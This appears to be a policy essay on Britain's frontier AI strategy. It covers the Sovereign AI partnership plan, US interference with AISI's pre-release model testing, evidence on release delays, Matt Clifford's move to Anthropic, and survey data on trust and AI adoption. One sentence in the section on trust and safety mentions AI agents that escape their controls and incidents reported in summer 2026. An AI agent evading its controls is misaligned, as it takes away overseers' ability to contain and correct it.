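In the plan DSIT published, Clifford wrote that by 2030 Britain's security might depend on having "national champions" at the frontier of AI. He did not expect private investors to fund a new challenger alone, so he wanted ministers to act more like Japan's industry ministry or Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s, which steered money into chosen industries.

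A new unit, UK Sovereign AI, was to invest in frontier companies, find them sites for data centres, give them access to valuable public data, help them recruit from abroad and arrange work with the security services. In exchange, it was to secure a share of the profits for Britain and influence over how the companies govern frontier AI.

Clifford did not explain how the exchange would work. For it to give Britain a say over AI's "values, safety and governance", four things have to be true:

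1. The companies that make frontier AI decide how safe it is and whose values it reflects.
2. Britain can buy a large enough share of them, or offer them something they would struggle to get elsewhere.
3. The companies will give Britain a say in return.
4. That say will still count when a company, or its own government, disagrees with Britain.

Companies do make most of the important decisions, such as how to train a model and when to release it, but the rest of the argument is weaker.

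### What Britain has to offer

The plan led to a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund in 2026, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. If a leading developer is worth £200 billion, the whole fund would buy 0.25% of it, which is unlikely to bring a board seat. The same money would buy a 20% stake in each of 50 startups worth £50 million apiece. Ministers would have a real say in those startups. The startups don't decide what the most powerful models can do, though Clifford was betting that one of them eventually would.

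Other countries can also offer data centre sites and eager customers, and Clifford assumed that most advanced economies soon would. Britain's expertise is harder to copy. Without specialists in chemical weapons, many of whom work for governments, a company cannot easily judge whether its model would help someone make one. AISI's reports have led OpenAI to fix some safeguards, although the company chose which advice to follow. Britain has therefore had some influence without owning a stake in the company or passing a law.

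UK Sovereign AI could also make companies promise AISI early access to their models in return for data centre sites. A court could enforce that promise, but it would bind only companies that wanted the sites. Ministers have had chances to ask for such terms. The law firm King & Spalding described "a wave of government partnerships and investment deals" with major AI firms in 2025.

### When Washington disagrees

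In mid-2026 the Trump administration blocked access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over national security concerns and restored it only after weeks of negotiations, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. In August the White House finished a framework for evaluating advanced models but planned to show the details only to the companies taking part. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that American allies would have to guess how it worked.

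The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. An official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

Washington reversed the request in October after Narayan lobbied behind the scenes, according to a Telegraph report cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). This is the best evidence that partnership works, because Narayan got the access back without threatening anyone. AISI's reputation presumably helped. But he had to persuade the White House, and the companies' goodwill towards Britain had not been enough.

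A British law might not have helped either. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, so a duty to submit models before their release in Britain would not yet have covered it. Even a broader duty would have left Anthropic choosing between the British and American governments, and the American government can do the company much more harm.

### Google DeepMind, a British maker with an American owner

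Google DeepMind is the hardest company to fit into Clifford's distinction between makers and takers. He called the London company a "local winner", but Google has owned it since 2014, so Britain hosts a frontier developer that it doesn't control.

Britain has more leverage over Google DeepMind, which is based in London, than over OpenAI or Anthropic, provided it is willing to legislate. Parliament can regulate a London laboratory more easily than a company that only sells subscriptions in Britain, because inspectors can visit the offices and courts can fine a business with staff and property in the country. Google could move the work abroad, but some of its researchers would probably rather join a rival than leave London.

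Without a law, Google DeepMind's London headquarters has mattered less. TIME reported that AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. Butcher lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models AISI could test again after Washington's reversal in October. Other reports of the American request name only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unclear whether Google had also stopped sharing unreleased models. If it had, its American ownership mattered more than its London headquarters.

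Britain still gains a lot from having the company here, including jobs, taxes and experienced researchers who may start their own firms. But these benefits are economic, and Clifford claimed they would come with a say over safety.

### The case against acting alone

Reynolds made the opposite case on 6 December 2026, saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). A legal step would be "counterproductive" if it meant Britain "lost access to the frontier models", according to *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026).

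This is a serious argument because defenders need good models too. Smith gives the example of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. In October 2026, someone used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in it. If a law meant to protect Britain left its security teams with only last year's models while criminals had the newest, it would make the country easier to attack.

Washington might also retaliate. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a 2025 paper on British AI regulation, says the case against regulating could be stronger if the Trump administration treats foreign rules for American models as overreach. It also warns that companies may leave the market if Britain asks for things they don't already do.

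However, Reynolds conflated two kinds of law. He argued mainly against legislation to slow AI down, which one medium-sized country cannot do alone. But he also rejected compulsory testing, which would not limit how fast anyone develops a model. Many companies already let AISI test their models voluntarily, so requiring them to continue would give them little extra reason to leave.

### What the study of delayed releases found

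Smith supports the access argument with a GovAI study, *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which found that 7% of model releases reached Britain later than the United States or not at all. The study covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The researchers checked when each model became available in each place, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay.

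| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model of the time | 71 days, for the Claude 3 Opus web app | None |

The percentages imply about 41 cases in the EU and 26 in Britain. Their sum is close to the study's total of 68, which suggests that a model delayed in both places was counted twice. The researchers "tentatively" attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or a lack of support for local languages.

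So the study is reasonable evidence that regulation caused some delays, but not proof. Nobody can observe when a company would have released its model under different rules, and a company that dislikes a law has a motive to blame it for a delay when the product wasn't ready. The gap between Britain and the EU is informative because their data protection laws are similar. GovAI thinks the EU enforced its law more aggressively and was slower to explain how it applied to AI. Some of the gap could have other causes, such as the many more languages a company has to support when launching in the EU.

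The more important limitation for Reynolds's purposes is that most of the regulatory delays seem to come from data protection law, especially the rules on training AI with personal data. Britain had no frontier safety law during those eight years, so none of the British delays is evidence of what such a law would do.

The EU's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, is the nearest thing to a test. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed anything, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or Britain. This evidence is encouraging but early, because the EU could not enforce those duties until August 2026.

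GovAI also concluded that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. Markeviciute (2026) reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that John Lidiard, one of the researchers, wants policymakers to treat delays as "a factor" when they design AI rules. His advice supports drafting a law carefully, but it falls well short of a case against having one.

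### Would companies leave over a testing law?

In his foreword to the action plan, Kyle calls Britain the third-largest AI market in the world. If a developer earned £300 million a year here and a testing law cost it £5 million a year in staff time, leaving would make no commercial sense.

If AISI needed a model for six weeks before its British release, though, the developer might well launch in America at once and in Britain six weeks later. It would lose at most about £35 million in British sales, and probably far less, because customers would go on using the previous model. Delaying the American launch to match could cost it much more.

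Delay would inconvenience British businesses. It would also weaken the law, because AISI would be testing a model that criminals abroad could already use. British hospitals and banks could still learn from the tests what to prepare for. But only a country whose market is worth a worldwide delay to companies, or several countries acting together, can make them wait everywhere.

Even a large market may not be enough to spread a country's rules abroad. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of whether EU rules will shape AI products elsewhere, says strict Chinese rules would not necessarily spread in the same way. Britain has a smaller market than the EU or China, so it would do better to copy duties that companies already meet than to invent its own. *From Turing to Tomorrow* similarly suggests that Britain align its rules with the EU's and with the safety commitments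 companies have already made.

There are now several such duties to copy:

- **The EU** published a code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. The French company Mistral reportedly committed to it early on, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).
- **California's** frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, as eTrade for all notes.
- **The American government's** AI task force said on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times.

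These examples don't prove that companies would accept the same from Britain. Several of the leading developers have their headquarters in California and can't easily stop doing business there, and companies would lose far more customers by leaving the EU than by leaving Britain. But once a company has written an incident report for Washington, sending a copy to London takes almost no extra work. Reynolds's argument is therefore weak against a reporting duty and somewhat stronger against compulsory testing before release, particularly if Britain is the only country to require it.

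If Britain stays out of the way, it depends on decisions it cannot influence. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, said in October that the AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models, Butcher reports. British hospitals could suffer from such a theft, yet no British rule requires the companies to prevent it. Some people conclude that Britain should buy less foreign technology, an argument Kelly (2026) covers in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. That would take years, during which the hospitals would still be exposed.

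Burnham has kept the option of introducing protections before the G20 reaches agreement, according to Business Quarter. A credible threat to legislate could help him in talks with the companies, even if he never carried it out. But his business secretary made the threat less credible by ruling out the main step he could threaten to take.

### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

Partnership also depends on who bargains on Britain's behalf. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had hired Clifford, who wrote the plan to make Britain the "best state partner" to frontier companies. According to The Stack, he would be managing director for international affairs, leading Anthropic's work with governments outside North America, such as Britain's.

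Matt Clifford planned to keep chairing ARIA, the public research funder, while working for Anthropic. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that ARIA held a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it did with other AI providers. Anthropic said that Clifford had no part in those commercial discussions and would recuse himself from anything involving the company. It also said that ARIA and the business department had agreed to the arrangement (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

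Chi Onwurah was not satisfied, and in a House of Commons letter of 4 September she asked Narayan how the government had protected ARIA's independence, what assessment it had made before letting Clifford stay, and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusal.

Clifford decided to resign two days later, saying he did not want his new job to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (House of Commons, 2026), the Commons business committee then asked Reynolds about the original decision to let him stay.

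The science minister, McDonald (2026), told Onwurah on 18 September that officials had learned of the Anthropic job on 31 July, assessed the conflict of interest under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would withdraw from decisions that could benefit Anthropic and must not use ARIA's information to help the company. He would remain as chair until 6 November to allow an orderly handover. Until then, ARIA could not agree any new partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying the safeguards.

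This was a fairly full answer about procedure. It also confirms that officials knew about the job for a month before the public did and thought they could manage the conflict. That judgement lasted four days after the job became public. Someone who is recused from a decision about a grant still knows about ministers' plans.

Others have made moves like Clifford's. Rishi Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic, and the committee that vets former ministers' jobs saw "a reasonable concern" that people could think he offered the company unfair access and influence. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* records that officials knew of no specific information that would give Anthropic an unfair advantage, and that his role would not include advice on particular British policies. Liam Booth-Smith, who had worked for Sunak in Downing Street, also joined Anthropic.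 The UK government's *Advice Letter Liam Booth Smith External Affairs Anthropic* says that he had observed a May 2023 meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, but that the committee saw only a limited risk that the job would look like a reward.

None of this is evidence that anyone broke the rules or traded a favour. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, complains instead that British startups must now compete with a very well-connected lobbyist who was supposed to be their champion. That is a fair point about the plan's "national champions", although Clifford had always wanted Britain to work with the existing frontier companies too.

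The moves matter more under a policy of partnership than under a law. When Parliament sets a duty, anyone can read it and check whether officials enforced it. Clifford's plan did not specify what Britain should receive in exchange for its money, data and sites. So if an official who hoped to work for a frontier company asked for too little, others would find it very hard to tell.

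## Do safety and public trust lead to more AI adoption?

Safety rules may persuade some people and firms to use more AI, but British surveys don't show how many. Most people say laws would make them more comfortable with the technology. Yet people have taken it up quickly since 2022, even though Britain has no general AI law and they have become more worried about AI. Firms that hold back mostly say they see no use for AI or lack the skills.

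Ministers accused of pushing protection aside for growth usually reply that AI spreads faster when people think it is safe. Many of their critics believe this too.

### Who makes the argument

The argument has three links:

1. Rules and independent checks make people trust AI.
2. People and firms that trust AI use it more.
3. More use makes the economy grow.

In January 2025, DSIT told Clifford that the right regulation would drive trust and adoption. A year later, in its progress update, DSIT called safe and trusted AI "a precondition for growth and public service transformation". This is a stronger claim, because it means that AI cannot bring growth without trust.

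Parker, of the Ada Lovelace Institute, argued that making AI "safe before sale" would bring public confidence and wider use sooner, and warned that weak regulation could stall the government's plans. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants faster adoption, warned in *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025) that ministers would struggle to carry out the action plan without broad public support. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that AI would not spread through the economy "if AI is not trusted".

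They disagree about policy. Parker wants robust regulation and independent oversight, and the committee wants legal powers over frontier developers. The Tony Blair Institute thinks Britain's sector-by-sector approach is sound. It would fill the gaps in existing law, strengthen regulators, train people to use AI and invite the public into places that already use it. Ministers have so far relied on AISI, voluntary testing and a market in AI assurance.

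All of them can use the same argument because it doesn't specify how much protection people need before they trust AI. It also doesn't require the protection to work, since a good advertising campaign could raise trust in an unsafe product, at least until the product hurt someone. The Tony Blair Institute tries to rule this out by asking for "justified trust", which it says marketing alone cannot produce.

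Ministers have sometimes treated public fear as the problem. On the day the plan came out, Kyle told the Commons that "a fearful public" had too often failed to grasp the potential of new science, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). If they are right, a minister might reasonably try reassurance before regulation, since it is easier.

### What people tell pollsters

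The most quoted British figure on the subject also comes from *How do people feel about AI?*, a survey the Ada Lovelace Institute ran with the Alan Turing Institute. In it, 72% of respondents said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey in late 2022. The institutes warn that the make-up of the two samples differs, so some of the rise may not be real.

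The government runs an annual survey, DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024). The Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks about AI in its regular poll, most recently in *Public opinions and social trends, Great Britain: June 2026*. Two commercial polls, by the polling company YouGov and the consultancy EY, add questions about trust and long-term danger.

| Poll | When | People | Subject of the question | Result |
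|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute | October to November 2024 | 3,513 | What would make you more comfortable with AI? (several answers allowed) | 72% laws and regulations; 65% a way to appeal against AI decisions |
| DSIT | Published December 2024 | Over 5,000 | General attitudes to data and AI | Concerns dominate |
| Tony Blair Institute and Ipsos | May to June 2025 | 3,727 | Barriers to using generative AI | 38% lack of trust in its content; 32% privacy |
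| Ada Lovelace Institute, reported by Parker | Late 2025 | 1,928 | Should AI products wait "until they are proved to be safe, even if this slows things down"? | 89% agreed |
| YouGov | December 2025 | 1,287 | Could AI eventually threaten humanity? | 75% concerned |
| EY | Published May 2026 | 1,000 | Recent use of AI | 74% had used it in the past six months |
| ONS | June 2026 | 3,510 | Does AI bring more risks or more benefits? | 38% more risks; 13% more benefits; 43% equal |

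The description of DSIT's results comes from Trendall (2024), *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'*. ITPro's *AI adoption is accelerating in the UK* gives more of EY's figures: 43% of people trusted companies that use AI in their services, and 41% trusted government agencies to manage AI-related data.

These polls are good evidence that people want regulation. In Parker's poll, 82% supported mandatory safety testing, and only 38% thought it important to "keep up with other countries on AI, even if this means lighter rules". The second question is a fair test because it tells people that strict rules might mean falling behind other countries. A democratic government has reason to take these answers seriously even if regulation doesn't increase adoption.

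They are much weaker evidence for the first link. People in the 2024 survey could tick as many measures as they liked without giving anything up. "Laws and regulations" might have meant a ban on facial recognition to one person and compulsory testing of frontier models to another. The 89% figure has a similar weakness, since few people will tell a pollster they favour selling products nobody has shown to be safe. Some might hesitate to require proof of safety if the delay meant a longer wait for a cancer scan.

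A better test would measure people's trust before and after a law takes effect, and compare the change with that in a country that did not pass one. Researchers could do this for the EU's AI Act, using Britain as the comparison.

### Trust and safety can come apart

The argument also assumes that making AI safer makes people trust it more. The 2024 survey gives a reason to doubt this, because 62% of respondents wanted an explanation every time AI makes a decision that affects people, and only 8% thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation.

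Suppose one system wrongly refuses five in every 100 benefit claims but can explain each refusal, while another wrongly refuses three but cannot explain any. Most people would probably trust the first more. They might be right to, because an explanation would help people who were wrongly refused to appeal.

Openness about danger could also improve safety while reducing trust. If companies had to report every time an agent escaped its controls, engineers could learn from the reports, but the public would read far more stories about AI going wrong. The committee wrote that the incidents of summer 2026 had damaged trust. The ONS poll cannot confirm this because it ended on 28 June, before ministers gave Parliament their account of them.

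People also don't always distrust the least safe uses of AI. In the 2024 survey, people thought the benefits of police facial recognition outweighed their concerns, although a court had ruled one force's use of it unlawful. Black people are the most likely to suffer from its errors, and 57% of them were concerned about it, compared with 39% of the public. A government that aimed only to raise average trust would have little reason to deal with these problems.

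### Use rose without the laws

AI use in Britain grew quickly without a general AI law, which suggests that many people did not need laws before they would use AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, around the time of the Ada Lovelace Institute's first survey. Over the next two years, Britain passed no general AI law, and the share of people who said laws would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72%. By the second survey, 40% of people had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

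Of every 100 people in the second survey, 72 wanted laws and 40 had used a language model. Those add up to 112, so at least 12 people must be in both groups. If users were as likely as everyone else to want laws, the overlap would be about 29. On these assumptions, roughly 30% to 72% of users had used a language model without the laws that would have made them more comfortable.

AI use also grew over a longer period as public concern rose. The share of people telling the ONS that AI brings more risks than benefits rose from 26% in November 2023 to 38% in June 2026. By then, only a third of adults said they had not knowingly used AI in the past year. ONS's *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026) reports that the share of businesses with ten or more staff using AI rose from about 12% to 35% between September 2023 and June 2026.

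Use might have grown even faster if the law had protected people better, and none of this rules that out. If a good law had persuaded one in ten of the 60% of people who had not used a language model to try one, 46% of the public would have used one by late 2024 instead of 40%. But the one-in-ten figure is invented, and a survey about comfort cannot measure the real effect.

People may use AI they distrust because an employer expects it, a search engine puts an AI answer at the top of the page, or the task is too trivial for a mistake to matter. Some also use it for things that do matter. Verian's *Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose* (2025), a poll of 1,427 adults, found that 21% were getting legal, financial or personal advice from AI, and that 60% of those people worried about whether the results were accurate.

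Rising AI use despite low trust weakens the economic argument for safety rules, because adoption is evidently happening anyway. A minister who wanted the rules only to encourage adoption could look at the ONS figures and decide they were unnecessary. But the case for protecting people gets stronger as use rises, because a fault can then hurt more of them.

The opposite reading is that people who use AI without trusting it might stop after a serious accident. This is plausible, particularly for products they can easily do without, but a poll of their current feelings cannot predict it.

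### Are people who trust AI more likely to use it?

Public trust and AI adoption are linked, but it is uncertain which causes the other. The Tony Blair Institute found that 56% of people who had not used generative AI in the past year saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it at work every week. The gap remained after the institute controlled for age, gender, education, income, occupation and ethnicity. With the same controls, weekly users were 20% more likely than less frequent users to see AI as an opportunity for society.

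The institute accepts that the relationship between trust and AI use is "potentially circular". One office worker may avoid AI because she thinks it is dangerous. Another may be just as worried until her employer gives her Copilot and she finds that it mostly writes routine emails. Both would add to the same correlation, but only the first is evidence that distrust prevents use. If most people are like the second, ministers could raise trust by giving people AI tools, without any new safeguards.

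Helen Margetts, an Oxford professor who contributed to the institute's paper, came closer to the government's argument when she said that enthusiasm for AI was strongly related to people's trust in public institutions to manage and regulate it (Margetts and Mökander, 2025, *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*). This too is a correlation. People who trust public institutions may simply be more optimistic about many things, including new technology.

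The 38% who named lack of trust as a barrier doubted whether AI's answers were true, which is different from doubting whether a regulator would protect them. A law requiring AISI to test whether models can help with biological weapons would not stop a chatbot from giving a false train time. Younger people were more likely than older people to name this barrier, even though they use AI more.

Age also complicates the link between trust and adoption. The ONS found no difference between age groups in the share who thought AI brought more risks than benefits. But 66% of people aged 70 and over had not knowingly used AI in the past year, compared with 20% of those aged 16 to 29. The older group were the most willing to trust AI with medical diagnosis and treatment decisions (29%, against 13% of the youngest).

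The generations did differ in whether they expected to benefit from AI. Only 16% of people aged 70 and over thought they would, compared with 47% of the youngest group. Usefulness therefore seems to explain their different habits better than fear does. A year earlier, however, the Tony Blair Institute had found that 41% of people aged 65 to 74 saw AI mainly as a risk, compared with 16% of those aged 16 to 24. Pollsters may get different answers when they ask people to choose between risk and opportunity.

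The second link, from trust to adoption, works differently when somebody else decides to use the AI. A person who distrusts ChatGPT can avoid it, but a benefit claimant cannot opt out of the welfare department's fraud model. Departments can adopt AI without the public's permission, even though only 4% of people told the ONS they would trust it with decision-making in government.

Distrust can stop a public project when people are able to refuse, as it did with the NHS's care.data scheme. So the government's argument is probably strongest for health data and other projects that depend on public cooperation. It provides much less reason to protect people who have no choice.

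### What firms say is stopping them

The most detailed evidence on firms comes from DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026). Between February and May 2025, researchers telephoned 3,500 businesses with at least five staff and asked what was stopping them from adopting AI, or had stopped them in the past, and how significant each barrier was.

DSIT reported that ethical concerns were the most significant barrier to AI adoption, but this is true of the minority of firms that had such concerns. The share of all firms that a barrier seriously affected is roughly the share that named it multiplied by the share of those firms that called it significant.

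| Barrier | Firms naming it | Of those, share calling it significant | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identified use for AI | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited skills or knowledge | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Lack of tools for developing AI | 48% | 64% | 31% |
| Too complex to integrate and scale | 29% | 70% | 20% |
| Unclear or uncertain regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
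| Cost | 23% | 76% | 17% |

Ethics and unclear regulation, the barriers most closely related to safety, each seriously affected about one firm in five. More than twice as many firms couldn't see a use for AI. A law requiring frontier AI testing would not lead a firm with no use for AI to buy it.

The government can still take some comfort from these figures. Among the 219 surveyed firms that were planning to adopt AI, 43% named unclear regulation as a barrier. The sample is small, but these are the firms whose behaviour a new rule could most easily change. However, they wanted clearer regulation, which need not be stricter.

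DSIT also interviewed 100 of the businesses at greater length. Most had some concerns about trust, especially over data security and accuracy, but said these had not prevented or delayed their use of AI.

Later surveys mostly agree. In the ONS business figures for June 2026, 41% of firms with ten or more staff reported no barriers. Among the rest, cost and lack of expertise were among the most common problems, while regulation and employees' concerns were less common. The Next Web (2026) contrasted these figures with Starmer's call for the country to "push past" its fears about AI, and concluded that fear was not the main thing holding firms back.

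*The Adoption Decade* (2026), by the employers' organisation CBI and the consultancy Oliver Wyman, likewise calls the barriers to adoption "practical", though its list includes uncertain regulatory routes and worries about data, alongside skills and an unclear business case.

YouGov found a different order among businesses with no plans to use AI, with 49% concerned about privacy and security and 30% seeing no value in AI. YouGov asked only firms that had decided against AI, which may explain why more of them had objections. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) found that 73% of businesses that handle digital data would be uncomfortable with outside companies using their data to train AI models. In the same survey, 41% already used AI.

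Parker's best evidence concerns organisations with professional duties. She cites a study by the Royal College of General Practitioners and the Nuffield Trust in which a large majority of GPs saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to using AI. She also writes that police forces had held back from newer biometric technology because they lacked confidence without a proper legal framework.

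If an AI tool gives bad advice and a patient dies, the GP who used it may have to defend that decision. If clear rules established which tools GPs could use and who was responsible for mistakes, GPs might adopt a tool without trusting it any more than before. Regulation can therefore increase use by clarifying liability. For doctors and police officers, this seems a more convincing mechanism than a general rise in public trust.

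### From use to growth

The third link has received less attention in the debate about safety, but it also has gaps. The Commons committee quotes OECD forecasts that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points to annual growth in British labour productivity over the next decade, which the committee calculates could be worth up to £38 billion a year in extra output.

Of the firms using AI in DSIT's 2025 survey, 56% thought their employees had become more productive, but only 12% reported higher revenue and 77% reported no change. These are the firms' own estimates, and AI has improved a great deal since then. A firm can also gain from AI by cutting costs, even if its revenue doesn't rise.

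More recent ONS figures suggest that many firms use AI but don't rely on it for much. Between late 2023 and June 2026, the average number of AI technologies used by firms with AI rose only from about 1.4 to 1.6. Just 10% of those firms said they used AI extensively.

Trust may matter more as businesses move to AI agents. A firm can read a letter drafted by AI before sending it, but a firm that lets an agent pay its suppliers has to trust it to pay the right people. In DSIT's survey, 32% of businesses expected or had met significant barriers to using agents, compared with 18% for tools that generate text. According to ITPro, EY found that only 14% of people in Britain were comfortable with fully autonomous AI.

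So the government's argument could be truer of future uses than of the ones these surveys mostly measured. But some of the barriers to agents are technical, and a finance director needs evidence that the agent works, which general public confidence in AI would not provide.

### Can assurance provide the evidence?

That is its purpose. In recommendation 29, Clifford had asked ministers to invest in new assurance tools and to build some of their own.

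Suppose a firm with 60 employees wants software to rank job applicants. The supplier says its product is accurate and fair, but nobody at the firm can check. An independent assessor could run the software on applications the supplier had never seen, compare its rankings with those of experienced recruiters, and see whether changing only an applicant's name changed the ranking. The firm could then choose between products based on their test results.

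There is some demand for AI assurance. *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs*, a survey of 1,320 small and medium-sized firms, lists "a need to see proof that it works" as a barrier to adoption, along with cost and skills. Assurance meets that need more directly than a frontier safety law would.

The government has begun to build the market for AI assurance. By January 2026, DSIT had published a roadmap for independent assurance, announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund and backed a new Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, which specialises in measurement standards. The fund's first round was due to open that spring. DSIT was also considering using the fund to test assurance methods alongside new AI products in its regional adoption hubs.

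That is progress on the recommendation, though £11 million is less than a twentieth of AISI's allocation in the 2025 spending review. DSIT's progress update does not name a finished government-backed tool that a buyer could use, or compare sales of certified and uncertified products.

If certified products sold better in such a comparison, the reason might be that well-run companies are more likely both to make good software and to get certified. A more convincing trial would show the certificate to a randomly chosen half of the buyers on a purchasing website and hide it from the rest. Any difference in sales would then be due to the certificate. The government buys enough software to run this trial itself.

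Assurance could also bring growth through exports, even if it didn't lead British firms to adopt more AI. The committee thinks Britain's expertise in testing could make it a leading exporter of assurance services.

However, a certificate is useful only if the test behind it is reliable. If the supplier pays the assessor and can choose a more lenient one next year, the assessor has a reason to be generous. A software update can also make last year's result worthless. More than three-quarters of people in the 2024 survey thought it very important for the government or independent regulators to have safety powers, such as being able to stop a harmful product, and a voluntary certificate doesn't give anyone that power.

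The recruitment firm also can't be relied on to look for some of the risks. It wants software that finds good employees quickly, and it might be satisfied with a product that unfairly rejects a few good applicants, since it would never meet them. The applicants don't choose the software or see its certificate, so assurance will protect them only if someone requires the assessor to test for harm to them.
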